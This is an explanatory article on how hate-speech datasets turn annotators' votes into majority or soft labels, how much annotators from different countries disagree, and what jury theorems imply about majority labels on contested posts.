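# Majority-vote and soft labels for contested hate speech when annotators come from several countries

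## How hate-speech judgments become labels

A broad definition published by the United Nations in 2019 describes hate speech as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another part of their identity. Researchers and social media companies build classifiers to find it. A classifier is a program that sorts posts into classes, here "hate" and "not hate". It learns from examples. Someone collects a few thousand posts, has people called annotators judge each one, and records a verdict, called a label, for each post. During training, the classifier adjusts itself until its output matches the labels as closely as it can.

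Annotators often disagree, partly because they come from different countries. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) gives the example of an abbreviation of "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan but a racial slur in the United Kingdom. An English-language dataset can easily include annotators from both places. When their verdicts conflict, the dataset's makers can record either the verdict that most annotators chose (a majority-vote label) or the share of annotators who chose each verdict (a soft label).

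### From votes to a label

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English-language posts. People in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States and South Africa judged every post. The researchers recruited a pool of 1,061 annotators. Each annotator read a definition of hate speech with examples, then labelled a batch of 15 posts, choosing "hate", "non-hate" or "I don't know" for each. The researchers collected responses until each post had five definite votes from each country, so each post had a panel of 25 people.

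The researchers also discarded the work of annotators who failed hidden attention checks. Some of these checks were posts that every earlier annotator in every country had labeled the same way. This catches careless clicking, but it may also have removed a few attentive people with unusual views before any labels were computed.

Suppose a panel of the same shape judges one post. The votes below are invented.

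| Country | "Hate" votes | Majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | hate | 1.0 |
| B | 3 of 5 | hate | 0.6 |
| C | 3 of 5 | hate | 0.6 |
| D | 1 of 5 | not hate | 0.2 |
| E | 0 of 5 | not hate | 0.0 |
| All, pooled | 12 of 25 | not hate | 0.48 |

The majority label, or hard label, is the verdict that most annotators chose. The soft label is the share q = k/n, where k of the n annotators chose "hate"; the remaining share, 1 − q, chose "not hate". Either kind can be a country label, which uses only one country's annotators, or a pooled label, which uses all of them.

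In this example the pooled majority label is "not hate", by one vote, although three of the five countries have a "hate" majority and one of those is unanimous. The pooled soft label of 0.48 shows that the panel split almost evenly, which the majority label does not. But it would also be 0.48 if two or three people in every country had voted "hate", and that would be a very different post: one that divides people everywhere, as opposed to one that divides countries from each other. (The calculation counts every vote equally, and other ways of weighting the countries give other results.)

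When annotators choose among more than two verdicts, the soft label lists the share of annotators who chose each one. HateXplain, another hate-speech dataset, has three annotators per post and three verdicts: hate speech, offensive and normal. If two annotators choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", the majority label is "hate speech" and the soft label is 0.67 hate speech, 0.33 offensive, 0 normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in HateXplain's training portion.

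Some researchers adjust the raw share. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which concerns anti-immigrant hate speech on TikTok, uses (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if one extra person had voted on each side. Country A's unanimous share then falls from 1.0 to 6/7, or 0.86, while the pooled share hardly changes (13/27, still 0.48). The adjustment makes sense if the five people stand in for a larger group whose opinion is uncertain, but the raw share is correct if the label is only meant to record how those five voted.

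### Ties, missing answers and discarded posts

A panel of five people choosing between two verdicts can tie if one of them doesn't give a verdict. If one of the three "hate" voters in country B answers "I don't know" instead, the vote is two against two and the country has no majority label. The dataset's creators might bring in another annotator, break the tie in favour of "hate", or drop the post. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and found cases of all three.

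A soft label needs no tie-break, since two "hate" votes out of four give 0.5, but someone must decide which answers count in the denominator. Suppose one of country B's two "not hate" voters answers "I don't know" instead. Leaving that answer out gives 3/4, or 0.75 for "hate", and a reader who sees only that number cannot tell that anyone was unsure. Counting it as a separate category gives 0.6 hate, 0.2 not hate and 0.2 unsure.

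"I don't know" made up about 3 to 7% of the raw answers in CREHate, and Lee and colleagues found it more often on posts that split a country's own panel. Familiarity seems to matter too, since Australian annotators gave this answer about 5% of the time on posts from Australian sources and about 14% of the time on posts from South African ones. The country labels include none of these answers because the researchers kept collecting until they had five definite votes per country.

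The most drastic remedy is to drop contested posts altogether. The remaining dataset looks reliable because the posts that would have lowered the agreement score are gone. Wang and colleagues point out that the dropped posts are also the ambiguous cases a classifier will encounter in use.

### Following a rule or giving an opinion

Whether a split vote is a defect in the data depends on what the dataset's makers asked annotators to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, people apply a detailed written rule and the makers want them to agree. A split then means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and either needs fixing. In descriptive annotation, people give their own judgment, as in an opinion survey, and their differences are part of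 what the makers want to collect.

The same researchers ran an experiment to show how much this changes. They took 200 Twitter posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed and gave them to three groups of 20 people. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

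Average agreement was 73.9% in the descriptive group, 93.7% in the prescriptive group and 72.5% in the control group. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15, respectively.

The control group had a definition to apply, but its members agreed no more than people who were simply giving opinions. So a short definition does not make annotation prescriptive in practice, even if the dataset's creators intended it to, and some well-known hate-speech datasets supplied little more than that. Röttger and colleagues call the result an undesirable middle ground, because the labels neither reflect one consistently applied rule nor form an interpretable survey of opinion. All 60 annotators were based in the United Kingdom, so the experiment leaves open whether detailed guidelines would increase agreement as much among people from different countries.

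CREHate fits neither type neatly. Lee and colleagues gave annotators a short definition, but told them to label from their own cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would see the post. That is partly a request to predict compatriots' views. A South African annotator who finds a post harmless but expects most South Africans to call it hate could reasonably vote "hate". The dataset's country labels therefore mix personal opinion with guesses about national opinion, in proportions that cannot be determined from the votes.

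Even in descriptive annotation, not every disagreement is a difference of opinion. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" only for plausible differences, where the text is ambiguous or people see it differently, and treats slips of attention as errors. The distinction is sound, but a vote count does not show whether the minority in a three-to-two split held a different view or misread the post.

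### Three senses of "represent"

People who defend majority-vote or soft labels often say that their preferred kind represents the annotators better. "Represents" can mean at least three things here, and the better label may depend on which meaning is used.

Labeling can mean recording how this panel voted, which can be checked by trying to recover the votes from the label. A reader can recover the count, 12 of 25, from a soft label and the panel size, but not from a majority label. Finding out which countries the 12 votes came from requires a separate soft label for each of the five countries, because a pooled one doesn't show this.

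It can also mean **estimating what a wider population would say**. The panel is then a sample, and the label is only as good as the sampling. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes classifiers built to predict the spread of verdicts a population would give when only a few of its members have voted. Somebody has to choose the population, which could be adults in a country, users of a platform, or members of the group the post is about.

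A soft label from five annotators can record their judgments exactly and still be a poor estimate of how their country would judge the post. If 40% of a country would call a post hate, a randomly chosen panel of five would still produce a "hate" majority about 32% of the time. Röttger and colleagues think a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens of annotators per post, if not hundreds, and the largest panel they mention, 641 people, judged only 15 examples. Real panels are also not random samples. In CREHate, 73% of the South African annotators were in their twenties, against 3% of the American ones, so comparing those two countries' labels is partly comparing age groups.

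The third meaning is **giving a classifier a useful target**, and which target is useful depends on what the classifier is for. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where annotators' uncertainty is genuine, the spread of their verdicts is the correct thing to learn, rather than a noisy hint at a single right answer. Classifiers already output a probability for each class, so training them on a single verdict discards information they could have matched. Röttger and colleagues consider a company that moderates by a written policy and wants the same post to get the same treatment every time. For that company, the useful target is the verdict that the policy implies, which a survey of opinion does not supply, whether as a majority vote or as soft labels. The case for learning the spread is strongest where no such policy determines the right verdict.

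The five soft labels, one per country, are the best record of the votes on the invented post. They are weak estimates of national opinion because each comes from only five people. A platform with one worldwide rule might have no use for them as training targets, but training on the pooled "not hate" label instead would be rash, because a single changed vote would reverse it.

### What dataset makers do in practice

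Wang and colleagues report that most of their 135 datasets have one final label per post. They don't give an exact total, but they do count the methods for handling disagreement. A dataset can appear in more than one row.

| Handling of disagreement | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 48 |
| Additional annotators | 27 |
| Meetings to settle the label | 8 |
| Discarding posts with disagreement | 9 |
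| Other methods | 12 |
| Not applicable | 16 |
| Not reported | 31 |

Majority voting assumes that a true answer exists and is worth having, and that consensus among annotators reveals it. Both assumptions are reasonable for prescriptive annotation, but majority voting discards the differences that descriptive annotation is meant to collect.

The datasets also differ in how they define hate speech. Of the 135, 71 borrow an earlier definition, 41 use their own and 23 report none, so readers sometimes can't know what annotators were asked to judge.

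Information about the annotators is even scarcer. Only 18 of the datasets include their location or nationality, and 78 include no demographic information. Without location, nobody can compute a country label, even if the dataset keeps the individual votes. Tonneau and colleagues found that English-language datasets systematically lack this information. The gap matters most in these datasets because English-speaking annotators could come from almost anywhere.

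Incomplete reporting of annotation is not unique to hate-speech research. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract reporting details for 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers stated how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks but released the guidelines for only 34.1%. Without guidelines, a reader can hardly tell whether annotators were following a rule or giving opinions. For subjective tasks such as hate speech, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting both where annotators live and where they come from. Country of origin was reported so rarely in the 72 tasks they checked by hand that they could not get a stable estimate of how reliably their own readers had recorded it.

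## How much hate-speech judgments differ between countries

To measure how much countries differ, researchers need people in each country to judge the same posts, but many datasets that cover several countries don't include such judgments. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 9,600 comments from Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian YouTube channels and had three people from the channel's country label whether and how each comment referred to gender. The Nigerian annotators agreed with each other much less than the Indian ones did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 compared with 0.77 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). The Nigerian comments may have been harder to label, or those three Nigerians may have had more varied views. We can't tell from these labels whether Nigerians and Indians would disagree about the same comment, because no comment went to both groups.

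Three projects did send the same material to every country: CREHate (English-language posts), Multi3Hate (memes) and D3CODE (English-language comments, rated for offensiveness).

### Five countries and the same 1,580 posts

Lee and colleagues found that the five countries' majority labels all matched on 56.2% of CREHate's posts. One country differed from the other four on 25.5% of posts, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18.3%.

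Agreement between two countries averaged 78.8%, compared with 56.2% for agreement among all five. Both figures come from the same judgments, but the pairwise average also counts partial agreement. Five countries make ten pairs. When one country dissents, six pairs still agree, and when the countries split three to two, four pairs agree. The average is therefore 0.562 + 0.6 × 0.255 + 0.4 × 0.183 = 0.788.

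Australia and the United Kingdom agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. In eight of the ten country pairs, the majority label was "hate" significantly more often in one country than in the other. One post with a slur for Aboriginal people had a "hate" majority in Australia, the United Kingdom and South Africa, but not in Singapore or the United States.

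Agreement between countries varied somewhat with the source of the posts. Lee and colleagues took 980 posts from an older, mostly American collection and gathered the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 for each of the other four countries. Pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the older posts and 76.2% of the newer ones. Local slang and politics may explain some of the gap, but the researchers also selected the newer posts in a way that favours disagreement. Two people from the source country first voted on each candidate, and the researchers kept 50 posts per country with no "hate" votes, 50 with one and 50 with two. A third of the newer posts had therefore already divided two people from the same country.

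For the same reason, the 56.2% figure is not an estimate for an ordinary social media feed, where most posts are far from borderline.

### How often random panels disagree

Two panels as small as five people can reach different majorities even if nationality has no influence. As a control, Lee and colleagues drew two groups of five votes at random from the 25 for each post, ignoring country, and took the majority in each group. They counted how often the two majorities matched across the dataset and repeated the procedure 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

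Random mixed panels disagree on about 19% of posts, and panels from two different countries disagree on about 21%, so sorting the annotators by country adds only two points on average. Most of the 21% therefore comes from using small panels rather than from differences between countries.

Some pairs of countries are far from the average, though. Singapore and South Africa disagree on 26% of posts, seven percentage points more than random panels do. Australia and the United Kingdom disagree on 16%, less than random panels do, presumably because their annotators resemble each other while random panels mix people from all five countries.

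Lee and colleagues express the gaps in standard deviations of the random results. The average country pair is 2.6 standard deviations below the random mean, the pair of the United Kingdom and Singapore is 5.0 below, and the pair of Singapore and South Africa is 8.4 below. The pair of Australia and the United Kingdom is 3.2 above. With 1,580 posts, even a gap of two points is clearly distinguishable from chance.

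These numbers probably overstate the certainty because the control shuffles votes rather than people. The 103 Singaporean annotators cast 7,900 votes, about 77 each, while the 405 British annotators cast about 20 each. A few unusually strict or lenient Singaporeans could therefore shift their country's label on many posts. Shuffling spreads their votes over both groups, which removes their influence from the baseline but not from the country comparison. A gap of 8.4 standard deviations would very likely survive a stricter test that kept each person's votes together, but the average gap of 2.6 might not.

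Annotators also agree with their compatriots more in some countries than in others, which complicates comparisons between countries. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 among the Americans, 0.43 among the British, 0.41 among the Australians, 0.35 among the South Africans and 0.34 among the Singaporeans. Where compatriots split often, the majority label depends more on which five people happened to answer, so it will match other countries' labels less often even if the average opinion is the same. Singapore and South Africa have the two lowest alphas and are also the pair that agrees least. Their gap is some mixture of different opinions and less stable majorities, and comparing it with the random panels can't separate the two because those panels have the pool's average level of instability.

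A better check would compare two Singaporean panels with each other, but that takes at least ten Singaporean votes per post, and CREHate has five. *Seeing Hate Differently* (Cai and Zafarani, 2025) made a similar comparison between individuals by calculating how often two annotators who judged the same post chose the same verdict. Pairs of Singaporeans agreed less often than pairs of one Singaporean and one American. If nationality were the main influence on people's verdicts, the Singaporean pairs would have agreed more often.

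### Sarcasm, swearing and divisive topics

Lee and colleagues also tried to find out why the country labels differed. Two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 posts on which at least one country dissented and assigned a likely reason to each, using Sandri and colleagues' categories for annotator disagreement in general. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity in the post and 37.5% to subjectivity. Among the more specific reasons, sarcasm was the most common, followed by personal bias on divisive topics, swearing and posts that lacked necessary information.

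Each of these could have a cultural side. A swear word that is ordinary in one country may be shocking in another, and a foreigner may easily take a sarcastic remark about local politics literally. But the same things also divide people from the same country, and the categories were invented to describe those disagreements. The researchers also inferred the reasons from the text without asking the annotators, and their independent codes agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.556) before they settled the differences by discussion. The coding is therefore weak evidence that nationality caused the divisions, though it is a useful guide to what kind of post divides countries.

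### Memes in five languages

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, repeated much of this design with annotators who don't share a language. They took 300 English memes, had the captions translated into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and showed each version to at least five native speakers from one country: the United States, Germany, Mexico, India or China. They removed memes that relied on wordplay, and two native speakers checked every translation.

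| Share of posts or memes with matching majority labels | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| All five countries | 56.2% | 44% |
| Exactly four of five countries | 25.5% | 30% |
| Average pair of countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Two random mixed panels | 81% | 79% |
| Closest pair | 83.7% (Australia, UK) | 78% (US, Germany) |
| Most distant pair | 74.0% (Singapore, South Africa) | 67% (US, India) |

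Agreement between countries is about five points lower than agreement between random panels here, compared with two points lower in CREHate. Seven of the ten country pairs agreed significantly less often than random panels did. A larger gap is expected among countries that differ in language as well as in law, religion and politics, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because memes differ from text posts.

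Some of the gap arises because annotators in some countries call more content hateful overall. By majority vote, American annotators labeled 51% of the memes as hate and Chinese annotators 63%, with Mexico, Germany and India in between.

Agreement also depended heavily on the subject. It averaged 78% for memes about religion, 77% for ethnicity, 75% for political issues, 69% for nationality and 61% for the category that Bui and colleagues call LGBTQ+. In that last category, the American and German majority labels matched 73% of the time, and the American and Chinese ones only 42%. But the LGBTQ+ figures are based on very little material. The category has one topic, transgender people, and three image templates. If the 300 memes divide about evenly among the project's 15 topics, it contains around 20 memes.

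To explain the low agreement between the United States and India, Bui and colleagues recruited seven people who had ties to both countries and spoke English and Hindi. The recruits looked at the memes that the two countries had labeled differently and wrote down why they thought the labels differed. The researchers sorted these reasons into themes. Sensitivity around minority groups and differences in social norms made up 53.6% of the reasons, and political history and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries made up another 31%. Ambiguous annotation accounted for 10.3% and language errors for 5.2%. Bui and colleagues conclude that about 85% of the disagreement probably reflects culture.

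The 85% is too high as an estimate of how much of the disagreement culture causes. American and Indian labels differ on 33% of the memes, but in the study's own control, the labels of random panels differ on 21%. If nationality made no difference, most of the disagreement would therefore remain, though perhaps on different memes. Seven people who know both countries can probably find a cultural explanation for almost any split, including one that would have gone the other way with a different panel. The study could have tested this by including memes on which two panels from the same country disagreed, and counting how often the explainers found a cultural reason for those too. The themes are still believable as an account of what Americans and Indians see differently.

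### Countries and individuals

CREHate and Multi3Hate compare the majority labels of different countries, which makes sense if the aim is to produce one label per country. But two countries can have different majorities even when most of the variation in ratings is between people in the same country. Researchers need to analyse the individual ratings to find out how much of the variation is between countries.

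*Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018) collected 18,125 ratings from crowd workers from 50 countries, who scored the same social media comments for toxicity. Differences between countries were highly significant, but ratings varied more between individuals than between countries.

The most detailed estimate comes from *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), which asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 40 comments each on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The study grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Offensiveness is broader than hate speech, since a comment can be vulgar or insulting without attacking anyone's identity.

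A companion paper by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, attributes 39.5% of the variance in ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to differences between countries and 0.7% to differences between regions. The remaining 57% or so comes from differences between the comments and from variation that the model doesn't explain.

Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in both Oceania and what the researchers call the Sinosphere, a group of East Asian countries and Vietnam. The largest of these gaps, 0.39, is less than a third of the standard deviation within a typical region, which is between about 1.2 and 1.5, so knowing where someone lives would only slightly improve a guess about their rating.

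Part of the 39.5% reflects how people use rating scales rather than differences in their values. Some people choose high numbers on any scale and others avoid them, and each person rated enough comments for that habit to count as an individual difference.

Davani and colleagues tried to measure values directly. After rating the comments, participants filled in a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination). Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, while the country's average had no statistically significant effect. The researchers take this as evidence that personal values matter far more than national ones. The finding about individuals is solid, but the comparison with countries is less so. The estimated effect of the national average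 was larger, at 0.27 points (p = 0.087), and with only 21 countries, a real effect of that size could easily miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The experiment also tested the effect of a definition. Half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, and half relied on their own understanding. Regional differences were smaller among those who read the definition, with an F statistic (variation between groups relative to variation within them) of 15.2, compared with 19.0 among those who did not. Both values are highly significant. Detailed guidelines like those that greatly raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' British experiment might narrow the regional gap further, but Davani and colleagues did not test them.

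The share of variation due to individual annotators depends on which posts researchers choose. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyzes sexism labels on English and Spanish tweets and reports that differences between the tweets account for 92% of the variance, which leaves very little for annotators of any nationality. The results from D3CODE differ partly because half its comments were deliberately drawn from those that earlier annotators had placed near the middle of a toxicity scale. The individual annotator and their country would have almost no effect on labels for obvious slurs and plainly harmless posts, but a large effect on labels for borderline jokes.

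The tweet analysis also gives a reason to be cautious about reading demographic effects off a regression. Annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist, while Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators. These groups presumably overlap, so the model may be splitting the behaviour of a few people into two large, opposite effects.

Even good information about annotators' backgrounds might not help much. In the toxicity ratings that *Who and What?* (2026) examines, no demographic category had an effect that held up in all three splits of the data. Only two annotator characteristics did: how comfortable the person was with seeing the comment, and how strongly they thought it should be removed. Both are so close to the toxicity rating itself that they don't explain much.

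### Small averages and sharp splits

American and Chinese majorities could disagree on most memes about transgender people even though country explains only 2.9% of the variance. That figure measures whether a country's annotators give higher or lower ratings across all comments, not whether they disagree about particular ones.

The average difference between countries can hide large disagreements on individual posts. Suppose people in two countries judge ten posts, and the same share in each country says "hate" on eight of them. On the ninth, 90% say "hate" in country A and 10% in country B, and on the tenth, these percentages are reversed. The average effect of country is then zero, even though the countries differ by 80 percentage points on two posts. If they also agreed on the tenth post, the average gap would be 8 percentage points, a tenth of the gap on the ninth.

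Slurs with a local meaning work like the ninth post. The abbreviation of "Pakistani" that Tonneau and colleagues describe would produce a large split between British and Pakistani annotators but hardly change either country's average over a few thousand comments. A statistical model can capture such splits with a separate term for each combination of country and comment, but D3CODE guarantees only at least three annotators per region for each comment, and with three those terms would be very imprecise. The model would then count this disagreement as unexplained variance, together with the effects of inattention and mood.

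Most posts also leave little room for disagreement. Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019), in *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found that people agreed less on moderately hateful comments than on those at either end of the hate scale. National differences, like personal ones, have the most effect on these moderate comments, and an average over all comments makes them look smaller because it includes the easy cases.

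Majority voting can also exaggerate differences between countries. If 45% of people in one country and 55% in another would call a post hate, opinion in the two countries is nearly the same, but with large panels their majority labels will usually be opposites. With panels of five, chance can easily reverse either label. Some of the splits in CREHate and Multi3Hate must be like this. Readers of a table of country labels can't distinguish them from splits like the ninth post, which the two publics really do interpret differently.

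### Whether the differences are cultural

Researchers usually compare countries to learn about culture, meaning shared norms, history and ways of reading a text. But they compare whoever signed up for paid annotation work in each country, and those groups also differ in ways other than culture.

CREHate is especially exposed to this problem because its annotators came from three recruitment services: Prolific for the Australians, British and South Africans, Amazon Mechanical Turk for the Americans, and Tictag for the Singaporeans. The two pairs of countries with the lowest agreement both include Singapore, so the low agreement might reflect Tictag's users rather than Singaporeans in general. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that using a single platform for each country may bias the results.

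Platform differences probably don't explain the whole gap between countries. American and British annotators came from different services and still agreed slightly more often than random panels. Multi3Hate is better evidence, because Bui and colleagues recruited all 445 annotators through Prolific and found a larger gap between countries than CREHate's. Davani and colleagues also used one platform for all 21 countries. Using a single platform removes differences in pay systems, interfaces and screening, but Prolific may still attract different kinds of people in India and Germany.

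Age doesn't seem to explain why the South African and Singaporean annotators in CREHate had the lowest agreement of any pair, since both groups were young. About 60% of the Singaporeans were in their twenties. The two groups differed more in religion, as 76% of the South Africans were Christian, compared with 27% of the Singaporeans. Age could still explain some of the disagreement between the South Africans and the Americans, who were much older.

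Differences between Singapore, South Africa and Britain are hard to separate from differences between racial groups, because all the Singaporean annotators were Asian, 77% of the South Africans were Black and 89% of the British were white. When Lee and colleagues grouped the annotators by race, gender or education instead of country, the labels also differed significantly. The researchers tested each characteristic separately, which can't show whether country still matters among people who are otherwise alike. CREHate may also have too few annotators for that comparison. It has roughly a thousand, while Cai and Zafarani calculate that seven of the recorded characteristics allow about 91 million combinations.

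Davani and colleagues had enough participants to adjust for age, gender and self-reported social status, one at a time, and the regional differences remained about as large. Participants in China gave by far the lowest ratings, below 0.6 on average, and two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50 years old, compared with half or fewer in every other country. The low ratings might reflect Chinese norms about language or just this particular group of people. The regional differences remained when the researchers left China out, so the main result doesn't depend on that sample, though the findings about China specifically might.

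Language is another possible cause. D3CODE's participants rated English comments, and the researchers admitted only people who said they read and write English well. In Egypt or Vietnam, such people are a minority and are likely to be more educated than average and more used to foreign media, which could make countries look more alike than they are. Countries could also look more different than they are if fluent non-native speakers miss the tone of a joke or don't know how strong a swear word is.

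Participants could answer that they did not understand a comment, and non-native speakers used this option least. The rate was about 6% in North America, Western Europe and Oceania and 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Maybe native speakers are more willing to admit confusion, or more likely to notice that a phrase has a meaning they don't know. A low rate doesn't prove that people understood what they read. Multi3Hate avoids this problem by giving everyone a version in their native language, but this introduces some translation errors.

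Even a perfect national sample could hide differences between groups within a country. Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, for example, may read a post about Malays quite differently, but CREHate records all of their members as Asian. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nationality is a starting point that misses cultural differences within each country.

The recruitment rules for both datasets also tend to sharpen differences between countries. Annotators had to be nationals and residents of the country and have spent most of their lives there. Bui and colleagues also required people to identify with a single culture, although they relaxed the residence rule when they ran short of Indian and Chinese participants. These rules make sense for studying culture, but they exclude emigrants, immigrants and people with mixed backgrounds, who are a normal part of any large annotator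 pool. National differences would probably be less distinct in a dataset that recruited English speakers from anywhere than in these two.

Lee and colleagues report one piece of evidence for a cultural explanation. They compared agreement between countries with an existing index of cultural distance, which measures how much national norms differ. Singapore and South Africa are far apart on the index (2.18), and Australia and the United Kingdom are close (0.14). Across the ten pairs of countries, agreement tended to be lower where cultural distance was greater (correlation −0.66). But the ten pairs come from only five countries, so they are not independent, and one unusual country affects four of them. If Singapore's annotators judged differently for a reason unrelated to culture, the correlation could be much the same.

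### Calling a post hateful and wanting it removed

Large opinion surveys avoid some of these weaknesses, since survey companies can match their samples to each country's population. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed a translated post to 13,475 people in ten countries. The post called for punishing a group and described its members as "filthy animals". Support for removing it or suspending the author's account ranged from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France.

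A gap of 26 percentage points between countries on a single, extreme post is large, and with more than a thousand people per country it can't be due to a small sample. Within countries, people also differed by similar amounts depending on their values. Before seeing the post, participants placed themselves on a scale from favouring free speech to favouring protection from harm. In the United States and Sweden, people near the protective end were about 30 points more likely to support removal or suspension than people near the free-speech end. The gap was smallest in Slovakia, at 11 points. An American who cares mostly about preventing harm may be closer to the average French view than to the average American one.

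But Theocharis and colleagues asked what a platform should do, and someone can call a post hateful and still want it left alone. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) covers both how hateful people find a post and what they want done about it. In 2019, the researchers showed 2,622 Germans and Americans a total of 20,976 invented posts, ranging from mild generalisations to death threats, and found no major difference in how hateful the two groups considered them. For instance, 83% of the Americans and 87% of the Germans who saw the statement that women should be killed rated it very or extremely hateful. The groups differed more on what the platform should do. The Americans wanted no action on 47% of the posts, and the Germans on 37%.

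The German and American labels are the most similar of any pair in Multi3Hate, which fits this result, although German majorities called more of the memes hate speech than American majorities did. So the 26-point range that Theocharis and colleagues found probably overstates how much their ten countries would differ if people were asked only whether the post is hateful.

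## What a majority label says about a contested post

The usual argument for settling a split panel by majority vote is that a group makes fewer mistakes than its members, because the others outvote one person's slip. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, turned this idea into a theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its premises, which look like this when applied to annotation:

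- Each post has a correct label, which does not depend on how the vote goes.
- Each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong, with the same probability p of being right.
- The annotators' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If these hold, the probability that most of n annotators are right (n being odd) is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

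Each term is the probability that exactly k annotators are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those k annotators. For five annotators who are each right 70% of the time, the terms are 0.309 for three right, 0.360 for four and 0.168 for five, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such annotators, the majority is right 98% of the time, and the probability approaches 1 as the panel grows.

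The theorem also implies that adding annotators makes the majority label less accurate when each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote among 25 is right 15% of the time.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority voting minimises errors for equally reliable, independent voters if both answers are equally likely beforehand. Hate speech in an ordinary feed doesn't meet that last condition. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that on average only 0.7% of randomly drawn tweets were hateful. If annotators were right just 70% of the time on every tweet, a tweet with five "hate" votes out of five would still have only a 33% chance of being hateful, because there are so many harmless tweets to mislabel. Real annotators do far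 better than that on plainly harmless tweets, but a narrow "hate" majority is still weaker evidence on a random tweet than in a dataset whose makers selected posts likely to be hateful.

### Annotators with different standards

The premise that each post has a correct label is the hardest to defend. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, collected 98 definitions of hate speech from academic papers, laws and online platforms. They concluded from these definitions and from interviews that people weigh several things, including threats of violence, insults to human dignity and the effect on the target. Someone who reserves "hate" for threats and someone who includes any demeaning stereotype can understand a post the same way, apply their own standards correctly, and still vote differently. The majority label for such a post can't be right or wrong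 until someone decides which standard to apply.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with elections. Some voters may choose the candidate who would best serve the public good, and others the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. A jury theorem applies only once that ambiguity is resolved. Asking people in five countries whether a post is hate speech, without saying whose standard to use, is ambiguous in the same way.

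A contested post has a correct label only if the dataset's makers choose a standard, such as British usage for deciding whether the abbreviation of "Pakistani" is a slur. Under that standard, annotators in Pakistan, where the word is neutral, would usually mislabel posts containing it. A panel of three Pakistanis and two Britons would probably produce the wrong majority label, and adding more Pakistanis would make that more likely.

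### Shared norms and correlated errors

Annotators usually work alone, but their errors can still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they share an influence, such as a common language or concepts. People from the same country share many such influences. If one member of a five-person Singaporean panel doesn't recognise an Australian slur, the other four probably won't either.

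Suppose annotators from one country are right 80% of the time on five posts out of six. On the remaining post, local usage misleads them and they are right only 20% of the time. Each person is still right 70% of the time overall, as in the earlier example, but the majorities are worse:

| Panel | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 70% |
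| Five people | 84% | 79% |
| 25 people | 98% | 83% |

A panel of annotators from the same country can't be more than five-sixths accurate, however large it is. On posts where local usage misleads these annotators, a larger panel does worse. One annotator is right about such posts 20% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 6% of the time.

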